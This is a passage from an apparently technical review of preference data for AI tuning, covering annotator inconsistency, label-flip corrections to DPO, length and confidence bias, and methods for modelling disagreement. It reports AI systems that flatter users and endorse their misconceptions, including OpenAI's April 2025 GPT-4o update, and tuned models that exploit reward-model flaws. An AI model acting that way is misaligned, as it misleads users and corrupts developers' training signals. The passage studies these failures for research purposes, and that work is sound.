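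The best evidence that annotators contradict themselves is 44 cases in which a person's scores differed widely even though the prompt, response and model were the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as showing no real preference and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These classifications are interpretations, because the researchers judged partly by topic, reasoning that nobody has strong views about a greeting. The earlier conversation could also have differed between ratings. The 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected only cases with large differences.

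### The 18.6% of harm labels

The paper claims that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. For this result, the researchers used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as child harm, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in that person's scores for random sets of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

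But a theme contains both mild and dangerous requests. An annotator who separates them will give more varied scores than one who rates everything as harmful, and so can count as less consistent. Removing such annotators would raise the average harm rating even if their judgments were stable.

The 18.6% is also hard to trace. In its appendix, PluriHarms repeatedly draws five annotators and takes a majority vote, with 50 points as the cutoff for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, changes the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changes it on 11 (7%). Neither percentage is close to 18.6%, though their sum is. PluriHarms also takes 64% of its prompts from the middle of the harm range, where a vote among five people can easily go either way. Splitting the annotators at random would show how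 many verdicts change by chance, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

Ghafouri and colleagues are right that developers should check whether people give the same judgment when asked again, but their figures don't establish how often people's judgments change.

### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers a more direct but small test. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that drew on stored information about them and one that didn't. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

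The remaining 32% may not all be reversals, because participants could also say that the responses were about the same. But the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so choices between more typical responses might be even less stable. If 68% is roughly right for other tasks, people agree with their own earlier choices only slightly more often than they agree with each other. Much of the disagreement between annotators would then come from each person's inconsistency.

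*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that people also often fail to notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as their choice. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the one they had rejected as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

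This shows that a written reason is weak evidence of a firm preference, but not that the original choices were random. Participants couldn't see the two responses side by side on the explanation page, and they had little reason to suspect a swap. Some of their explanations still described the response they had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps.

### What developers can do

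Screening works best against carelessness. A test pair with one nonsensical answer catches annotators who aren't reading, without excluding those with unusual tastes. Harder tests risk excluding both. The admission test for HPDv3 used professional artists' verdicts as the right answers, but *HPSv3* reports only 80% agreement among the artists themselves, so some candidates may have failed because they liked different pictures. Screening by background is unlikely to help, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency they measured.

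Repeating items is the cheapest way to check whether an annotator's preferences are stable. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to spot someone answering at random but not to rank careful annotators, because the rate at which a person gives the same answer has a standard error of about 10 percentage points over 20 repeats. Repeats also don't identify people who consistently misunderstand the question.

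Using more annotators per pair reduces the effect of individual mistakes and, if the developer keeps each vote, shows where opinion is divided. But more votes can't identify the better output when neither is better. A sensible compromise is to start with two or three judgments per pair and pay for more only when they conflict.

Clearer guidelines help when annotators understand the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving examples, asking separately about qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and offering an "unsure" option. Guidelines can also raise agreement by specifying what annotators should prefer. That is reasonable for factual accuracy, but on questions of taste or values it replaces the annotators' opinions with the developer's.

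Groups can also settle their differences before rating begins. For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), three disability organizations in Kenya and the US worked out with their members how they wanted to be shown in pictures. A leader from each then rated AI-generated images on the group's behalf. This gives the group control over the standard, but one person's ratings still vary. The researchers used additional ratings to check one leader's consistency and found the judgments reasonably coherent, though with some randomness.

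## What do wrong or contested labels do to the tuned model?

Random labeling mistakes weaken the training signal without reversing it. When labels conflict because people have different preferences, the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should learn.

### Random flips

Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, but a fault in data collection reverses 20% of the labels at random. A then wins in 74% of the labels: 72% from correctly recorded votes for A (0.9 × 0.8) and 2% from reversed votes for B (0.1 × 0.2). The Bradley–Terry model turns these shares into score gaps:

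$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20, \qquad \ln\frac{0.74}{0.26} = 1.05$$

The flips cut the gap by more than half. In general, a true preference *p* appears in the labels as ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*, where ε is the share of labels flipped. As long as ε is below one half, the more popular response still gets most of the labels, so a reward model with enough data will rank the two correctly. Strong preferences shrink the most. With 20% of labels flipped, even a unanimous preference appears as 80%, a gap of 1.39.

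*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how wrong labels affect tuned models, using language models that are now very old and small. A larger reward model, used in place of human judges, picked the better response in each pair. The researchers then corrupted up to half of these labels before tuning with DPO. While fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of errors lowered the tuned model's win rate against its untuned version by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Tuning still helped slightly with 45% of labels wrong, but did harm at 50%.

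Newer experiments have found moderate losses at realistic error rates. In *TLRS-DPO* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of responses to instructions, by 8.7%. Errors can also spread when tuning runs in several rounds. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) points out that noise makes a learned preference model less accurate, and iterative DPO uses that model to label new responses.

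### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows how often labels flip, the loss can compensate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive such a correction. Let *A* be the DPO loss on a pair with the right label and *B* the loss with the label reversed. Ordinary training sees *A* with probability 1 − ε and *B* with probability ε. The aim is to find weights *a* and *b* for the loss on the recorded label and the loss on its reverse, so that the errors cancel on average:

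$$(1-\varepsilon)(aA + bB) + \varepsilon(aB + bA) = A$$

The terms in *B* must add up to zero and the terms in *A* to one. Solving these two equations gives the robust DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{recorded}} - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reversed}}}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. For a pair with *A* = 0.55 and *B* = 0.85, the corrected loss is 0.45 if the label is right and 0.95 if it is wrong. The average over many such pairs is 0.55, the same as with clean labels.

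The correction assumes that the flip rate ε is known, is below one half and is the same for every pair. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues propose trying several rates and keeping the one that works best. The correction also can't recover the information lost to flipped labels, so by their analysis robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO with clean labels, which is 2.8 times at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%.

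In the main test of robust DPO, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive movie reviews from preference labels, 40% of which had been flipped. Robust DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88. The test was easy for the method because the researchers had removed pairs with similar scores.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, got a less favorable result with a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also tested a loss that doesn't need the flip rate. Writing *z* for the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, it is:

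$$\ell(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}, \qquad \ell(z) + \ell(-z) = 1$$

Because the losses for a label and its flipped version always add up to 1, flipping labels at random with probability ε turns the average loss into (1 − 2ε)ℓ(*z*) + ε. This is the clean loss rescaled and shifted by a constant, so the same model minimizes both. The loss has the same shape as the KTO loss and likewise limits the effect of any one bad label. The drawback is that the model learns which response is better but not by how much.

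The table gives the share of test prompts on which GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, preferred the tuned model's response to a reference response:

| Training data and loss | No added flips | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 79.6 |
| HH-RLHF, robust DPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 79.7 |
| HH-RLHF, symmetric loss | 85.8 | 84.4 | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 60.3 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 55.5 |
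| UltraFeedback, robust DPO | 60.4 | 58.1 | 56.6 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback, symmetric loss | 63.3 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 60.7 |

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, even when given the true flip rate. The symmetric loss did better throughout, but it was already ahead before any labels were flipped, so only part of its advantage comes from robustness to flipped labels. Ordinary DPO lost only about 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. This can't be compared directly with the much larger losses in Gao and colleagues' 2024 study, because a 50% win rate there meant no improvement over the untuned model, while the figures here compare the model with fixed reference responses.

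### Mistakes on close pairs

Real mistakes are more common when two responses are similar. Gao and colleagues also simulated mistakes of this kind, which did about as much damage as random flips at the same error rate but were easier to repair. Keeping only pairs with a clear difference in quality improved the tuned model, even when this removed more than half of the data. The same filter did not help against random flips, which are as common in clear pairs as in close ones. The gains are probably larger than a real developer would get, because the filter used the reward model that defined the right answers, and developers do not have such a model.

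*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates for each pair the chances that the label is right, is flipped, or states a preference where the two responses are tied, instead of assuming a single error rate. With 5% to 30% of labels flipped, it outperformed the other methods in a test on a small language model.

All these methods can go wrong if they treat a minority opinion as an error. Suppose 70% of people prefer one response and no labels are wrong, but the developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped. Robust DPO will then train the model toward an 83% preference for that response. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) makes an even stronger assumption, that without noise everyone would prefer the same response.

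### One score for people who disagree

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied reward models trained on preferences from people who judge by different criteria, when the data don't show who used which. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses compared equally often, the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average.

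Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **B** | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| **C** | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives B a 58% chance of beating A, when the true figure is 40%. If the dataset had not included C, A would have scored highest. B may still be a sensible choice, since nobody ranks it last, but the result depends partly on which other answers the developer included.

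A Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 point to everyone else, who find it annoying. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of users prefer responses without it, so the reward model scores those responses higher. The researchers proved that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, since mild and strong preferences produce the same label. The problem disappears if opinions vary randomly and by similar amounts for every response.

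HH-RLHF contains such a hidden criterion, because annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness data and 25.1% for one trained on both.

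### What to do with a split vote

Suppose ten annotators compare two responses and split seven to three. Developers can handle this in several ways:

| Approach | What the reward model learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The first response wins, as if the vote had been 10–0 | Hides the disagreement |
| Dropping the pair | Nothing | Leaves out contested subjects |
| Soft label | The first response wins 70% of the time | Doesn't separate a close call from a clash of tastes |
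| Average and spread | How good each response is and how much opinions of it vary | Hard to learn from comparisons alone |

Dropping disputed pairs makes sense if the disputes come from labeling mistakes. Otherwise, a developer who drops them from MultiPref, where 39% of pairs are contested, would lose much of the data on how people differ.

A soft label is the share *q* of annotators who prefer the first response. It enters the Bradley–Terry loss as a weight, with *d* as the gap between the two scores:

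$$\mathcal{L} = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

If the label keeps the vote shares, the loss for a 7–3 vote is lowest when the two scores differ by 0.85. With a majority label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

*Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) makes DPO more cautious by shifting each soft label away from the response the model currently favors. In one setting, a 70% label for the first response is treated as 56% if the model already favors that response and as 84% if it favors the second. Labels near 0% or 100% hardly move, so the model can be confident only when the annotators are confident.

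This caution didn't help at realistic error rates. With 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO had a win rate of 36.2%, and the best cautious version had 35.2%. The cautious versions did better only when 60% were flipped, by 1 to 2 points. At that level most labels are wrong, so any method that learns less from them has an advantage.

Kim and colleagues also tuned a model to decide which mothers in a health program should get calls from health workers. Flipping 30% of the labels raised the ordinary DPO model's score on a ground-truth measure by about 4%. The researchers suggest that the original labels were already unreliable and that the added noise kept the model from fitting them too closely.

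Image datasets often have only one vote per pair, so there is no vote share to use as a soft label. Minority-aware versions of DPO for image generators therefore estimate which labels most people would disagree with and give those pairs less weight. This reduces the effect of careless clicks, but also the influence of people with unusual taste, so "minority-aware" doesn't mean that the generator serves minorities better.

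### Scores with a spread

A reward model can also predict an average score and a spread for each response, as *HPSv3* does for images. Its loss treats each score as a bell curve and averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both curves. If the average scores differ by 2, the standard Bradley–Terry formula gives the higher-scoring image an 88% chance of winning. If each curve has a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 73%. The loss on a wrong label then falls from 2.13 to about 1.3, so the error does less damage.

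The benefit over the plain loss was small. Accuracy rose from 76.3% to 76.9% on HPDv3 and from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic. One likely reason is that the team had already dropped most disputed pairs from its annotated data, which left little disagreement to model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used the spread of predicted scores to avoid responses that do well by one criterion and badly by another. They ranked responses by a score near the bottom of the predicted range instead of by the average. When the reward model predicted a probability for each of several score levels, this method ranked the harmful response higher in 13.4% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the standard model, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 2 points lower.

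Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons don't determine the scale of the averages and spreads a model learns from them. Multiplying every average and spread by 10 leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. In their experiments, the averages and spreads from such a model were also strongly correlated, which suggests that the model had not separated quality from disagreement.

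Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, to individual responses. One records whether the response is better than a low threshold, and the other whether it is better than a high one. With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that has an 84% chance of passing the low one and a 16% chance of passing the high one must have an average of 0 and a spread of 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the average is still 0 but the spread is 2.

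With anchors, a reward model trained on MultiPref scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for one that predicted a spread without them. Anchors gave no clear gain on a second benchmark, PPE-P. The anchor labels came from a separate reward model or from AI judges, and the comparison models didn't have them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra labels rather than from a better estimate of the spread.

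### Scores with several peaks

When half the annotators love a response and the other half hate it, a bell curve describes their scores poorly. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) produce scores the way a diffusion model produces pictures, starting from random noise. Repeating this 32 times for one response gives scores that can cluster around more than one value.

The team compared these scores with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the scores matched the spread of human ratings better than simple alternatives did. For correctness, using the dataset's overall distribution of ratings for every response worked slightly better on two of the three measures. The scores formed separate clusters for 55.5% of the responses on which annotators clearly disagreed about helpfulness, but also for 37.6% of those on which they nearly agreed. Separate clusters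 are therefore only weak evidence that people disagree about a particular response.

The clusters were more useful for finding unreliable verdicts. On one test of helpfulness, the reward model picked the better response in 80.8% of pairs. Excluding the 30% of pairs with the least certain verdicts raised accuracy to 88.1%. A developer could send the excluded pairs to human annotators.

### Better predictions and better models

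A reward model that predicts labels more accurately won't necessarily produce a better tuned model. In the clearest example, from Fang and colleagues, a reward model trained on MultiPref's majority votes was right 75.9% of the time on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for one trained on soft labels. But when they used each to tune a small language model with reinforcement learning, the language model tuned with the majority-vote reward model soon degraded because it learned to exploit the reward model's flaws. The one tuned with the soft-label reward model held up better. Reward models that predicted a spread without anchors also led to degradation, while the anchored versions stayed stable and scored well. A separate reward model did the scoring, so the results still need confirmation from people.

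The diffusion reward model averaged 66.2 across several reward-model benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model trained on the same data. A language model tuned with the diffusion reward model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 71.5 for one tuned with ArmoRM and 59.4 before tuning.

This is weak evidence that the several peaks matter, though, because the method averages its 32 scores into one by default. When the team gave lower scores to responses with a wide spread, the choice of the best response improved by less than 0.4 percentage points. No such test exists for HPSv3's loss or for the risk-averse scores of Siththaranjan and colleagues, because neither project used its method to tune a model.

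## What unwanted habits do models learn from preference labels?

Collecting more preference labels averages out some random mistakes, but not the preferences that annotators share. If most annotators favor longer, more confident or more flattering responses, more labels only make that preference clearer in the data, and training rewards these traits as part of quality.

### How a slight lean becomes a habit

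Suppose annotators compare two equally good versions of an answer, one with a cheerful opening line, and pick the cheerful one 60% of the time. One might expect the tuned model to open cheerfully 60% of the time too. But the ideal solution for both reinforcement learning and DPO multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup>. With β = 0.1, the odds of the cheerful version rise by a factor of:

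$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.40}\right)^{1/\beta} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

A model that used the line half the time before tuning would now use it 98% of the time.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) ended each response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, and simulated annotators who favored some names. Most annotators favored one racial group's names, but a third leaned the other way, so the favored group won about two-thirds of the pairs that differed only in the name. The model signed with each group's names about equally often before tuning, but used the favored group's names 99% of the time after DPO.

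The labels alone can't show whether a preference for longer answers is a mistake. Ferrara and colleagues proved that the labels look the same whether longer answers really are better or every annotator is equally biased toward them, so the developer has to decide which is the case.

### Length

The best-documented habit is writing too much. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues tuned a now long-obsolete Llama model on three datasets: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack) and automatically labeled conversations (RLCD). To separate length from quality, they grouped responses from before and after tuning by length, in 20-token ranges (a token is a word or part of one), and measured how much the reward model's scores had risen within each group.

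| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response is the chosen one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens, before and after tuning | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the untuned model, ordinary tuning | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the untuned model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

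The 2% is a rough figure, because few WebGPT responses from before and after tuning had similar lengths. It rose to 15% when the researchers kept the model closer to its starting point.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a response was to a target length. AI judges rated the result about as highly as ordinary tuning. Their ratings depended on more than length, though. On WebGPT, the longest of eight responses from the untuned model won only 48% of the time, although these responses were longer than those from length-only tuning. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the reference model led the length-tuned model to add description instead of repetition.

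The labels favor longer responses only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72 among responses to the same prompt. The reward models learned little from most pairs and relied on a small set of easy ones, in which the longer response usually won. Verhoeven and colleagues found something similar in 2026 by training the same reward model on 25 subsets of a dataset. It memorized pairs with an obvious winner and relied on simple cues such as length to score new pairs.

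### Correcting for length

Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the data by removing pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the tuned model's answers were shorter than the untuned model's and beat those from ordinary tuning 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, so it had learned almost nothing besides length. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed.

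Another approach changes the loss. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, divides each response's gain in log probability, *g*(*y*), by its number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{g(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{g(y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big]\Big)$$

Averaging over tokens stops long responses from getting large scores merely because they have more terms to add up. If every token gains 0.05, a 200-token response gains 10 in total and a 100-token response gains 5, but their averages are equal. Averaging can't remove the annotators' own preference for length, however. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), SimPO, a relative of DPO that averages over tokens, produced shorter responses than DPO but favored length just as much.

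The same experiments suggest that converting scores into preference pairs can reintroduce length bias. The reward model behind the labels had a built-in correction for length. Methods that trained directly on its scores showed no length bias, but DPO and SimPO, which used only the information about which response in each pair won, did.

Ferrara and colleagues instead estimate the annotators' bias during training. Their loss adds a learned number θ:

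$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,] + \theta\,(\delta_w - \delta_l)\big)$$

Here δ is 1 for a response with at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and 0 otherwise. If θ is 1, a pair starts with a training weight of 0.27 if the longer response won, and 0.73 if the shorter one won despite the bias. Without θ, both kinds of pair would start at 0.5.

They used Llama-3.1-8B and MultiPref's human labels to compare this with two earlier corrections. R-DPO adds a length penalty to the DPO loss, and SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses. The last column shows how much better the tuned model's implicit scores predict human choices when the responses differ in length than when they don't. Ideally, this difference would be zero.

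| Method | Average tokens | Reliance on length (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 310 | – |
| DPO | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO | 344 | 3.4 |
| R-DPO | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 383 | 6.1 |

R-DPO produced the shortest responses but overcorrected, so the model favored shorter responses even where people preferred longer ones. Length corrections may also be less effective when tuning is done in rounds. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), R-DPO shortened responses by only 6% in iterative DPO, and a simple length penalty shortened them by 1%.

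Training a model to give shorter answers can make it more confident and less accurate. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward while tuning a small Llama model. Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions held steady. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Tuning without the penalty caused neither change. One likely reason is that caveats add tokens, so the penalty discourages them. The researchers also reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out such a side effect.

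### Confidence

Annotators also reward confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more when the answer sounded confident.

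Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality (0.68). Good answers may naturally sound more confident, so this correlation doesn't show that confidence caused the high ratings. The error check is stronger evidence because it compares the crowdworkers' marks with the researchers' own. Its main weakness is that the researchers who did the checking also held the hypothesis being tested.

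Hosking and colleagues found early signs that preference tuning passes this bias on to models. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had tuned on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received the same quality ratings. The models differed in many other ways, so preference tuning may not be the cause.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. To test whether annotators reward it, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They used these features to predict the annotators' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped a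 response win, but no single feature changed its chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also compared persuasive replies that agreed with a user's misconception with replies that corrected it and explained why. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

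A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), weakens the idea that annotators simply like agreement. It points out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, and it uses an AI grader to score how far responses agree with users' claims and whether those claims are valid.

| | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
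| Preferred response agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Community Alignment's figure is low partly because all its responses come from one model, which makes them more alike. But a gap remains among pairs whose responses differ in agreement, where the more agreeable response won 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

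Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the bias is weak and confined to certain kinds of claim. But a weak average bias can still do harm if tuning amplifies it, and correction matters most for the 23-point gap in Arena. The amount of amplification is hard to predict. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased as Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, but that choosing the best of several responses with the same preference model reduced others.

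### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

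The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and newer data. The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update anyway. The trial was a poor safeguard because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback used in training, so if users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both.

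OpenAI only partly blamed the new signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a later, more detailed account, it said that each of the changes "may have played a part" and that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, so it is unknown how much that signal contributed.

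OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to holding back models with behavioral problems even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and long-term satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some models before release.

### Pictures and voices

Image generators pick up stylistic habits. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), long tuning pushed pictures toward an anime or illustrated look when the prompt didn't ask for realism, and the generator sometimes added unrequested people. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), which covers filling in missing parts of pictures, reports that the reward model PickScore favors dim lighting, muted colors and simple compositions with little detail. Combining several reward models gave more balanced results. Both papers illustrate these habits with sample pictures, which are weaker evidence than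 a count over many prompts.

The evidence for lost variety is stronger. *ImageReFL* (2025) reports that tuning an image generator directly on a reward model's scores made its pictures for a given prompt much more alike. Automatic measures and a study with 20 people and 4,800 votes supported this. Preference pairs don't prevent the problem, because each label concerns individual pictures, not the variety of a set. The paper's remedy is to use the untuned model for the early denoising steps and the tuned one for the later steps. People found the results more diverse and closer to the prompt, but the method requires keeping both models.

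It is less clear whether preference tuning flattens delivery in speech. Listeners heard better intonation from Meta's conversational model after tuning, while the generator tuned on INTP's intelligibility pairs matched the target voice somewhat less closely. Labels that reward only clear words do not train a model to preserve expression. Length may be a smaller problem, since listeners favor long answers less than readers do.

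### Which remedies work?

Developers can teach a reward model to ignore a habit by adding training pairs that penalize it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) first tested reward models on pairs made of a response and an AI rewrite that exaggerated one feature and changed as little else as possible. The reward models disagreed with the majority of three people on 39.4% of these pairs. To create the new training pairs, the researchers took ordinary ones, exaggerated the feature in the rejected response and kept the original preferred response.

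| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores barely changed. The method backfired on flattery and lists because the reward models had not favored them more than people did, so the extra pairs overcorrected. Measuring a bias before training against it is therefore worthwhile. The added pairs are also not truly matched, since the rejected response was already the worse one before the rewrite.

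Separate scores for style and correctness give developers information that an overall preference doesn't. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. But asking separate questions doesn't make the answers independent. When the researchers showed annotators a response paired with the wrong prompt, annotators marked it down not only for irrelevance but also for factual errors and self-contradiction, which don't depend on the prompt.

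*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines several rewards to train image models. One reward model learns general appeal from about 5 million pairs of Arena votes, while other scores check for requested content and penalize unwanted additions. The training also randomly varies the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation, which makes it harder for the reward model to rely on those properties.

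Varying the order in which responses are shown evens out a preference for the second one, but it doesn't correct preferences for longer, more confident or more flattering responses, because those qualities don't depend on position.

Expert checking is the most direct remedy for confident errors and persuasive flattery, which more votes won't correct. To estimate how much perfect judgments could help, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 deliberately sycophantic responses to each misconception and had different judges pick the best one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the responses picked by Claude 2's preference model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a judge that always preferred the truth. Experts are too expensive to check everything, so their time is best spent on confident factual claims and on responses that agree with a user's doubtful claim.

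## How good, and how different, must the compared responses be?

Improving the chosen responses in a preference dataset usually also widens the gap between them and the rejected ones. To separate the effects of quality and gap, researchers mostly use AI labels or assume that a larger model's response is better, which lets them make pairs of almost any quality.

### Why the chosen responses might set a limit

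Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters most. They derive the model that minimizes the DPO loss, treating chosen and rejected responses as independent draws:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

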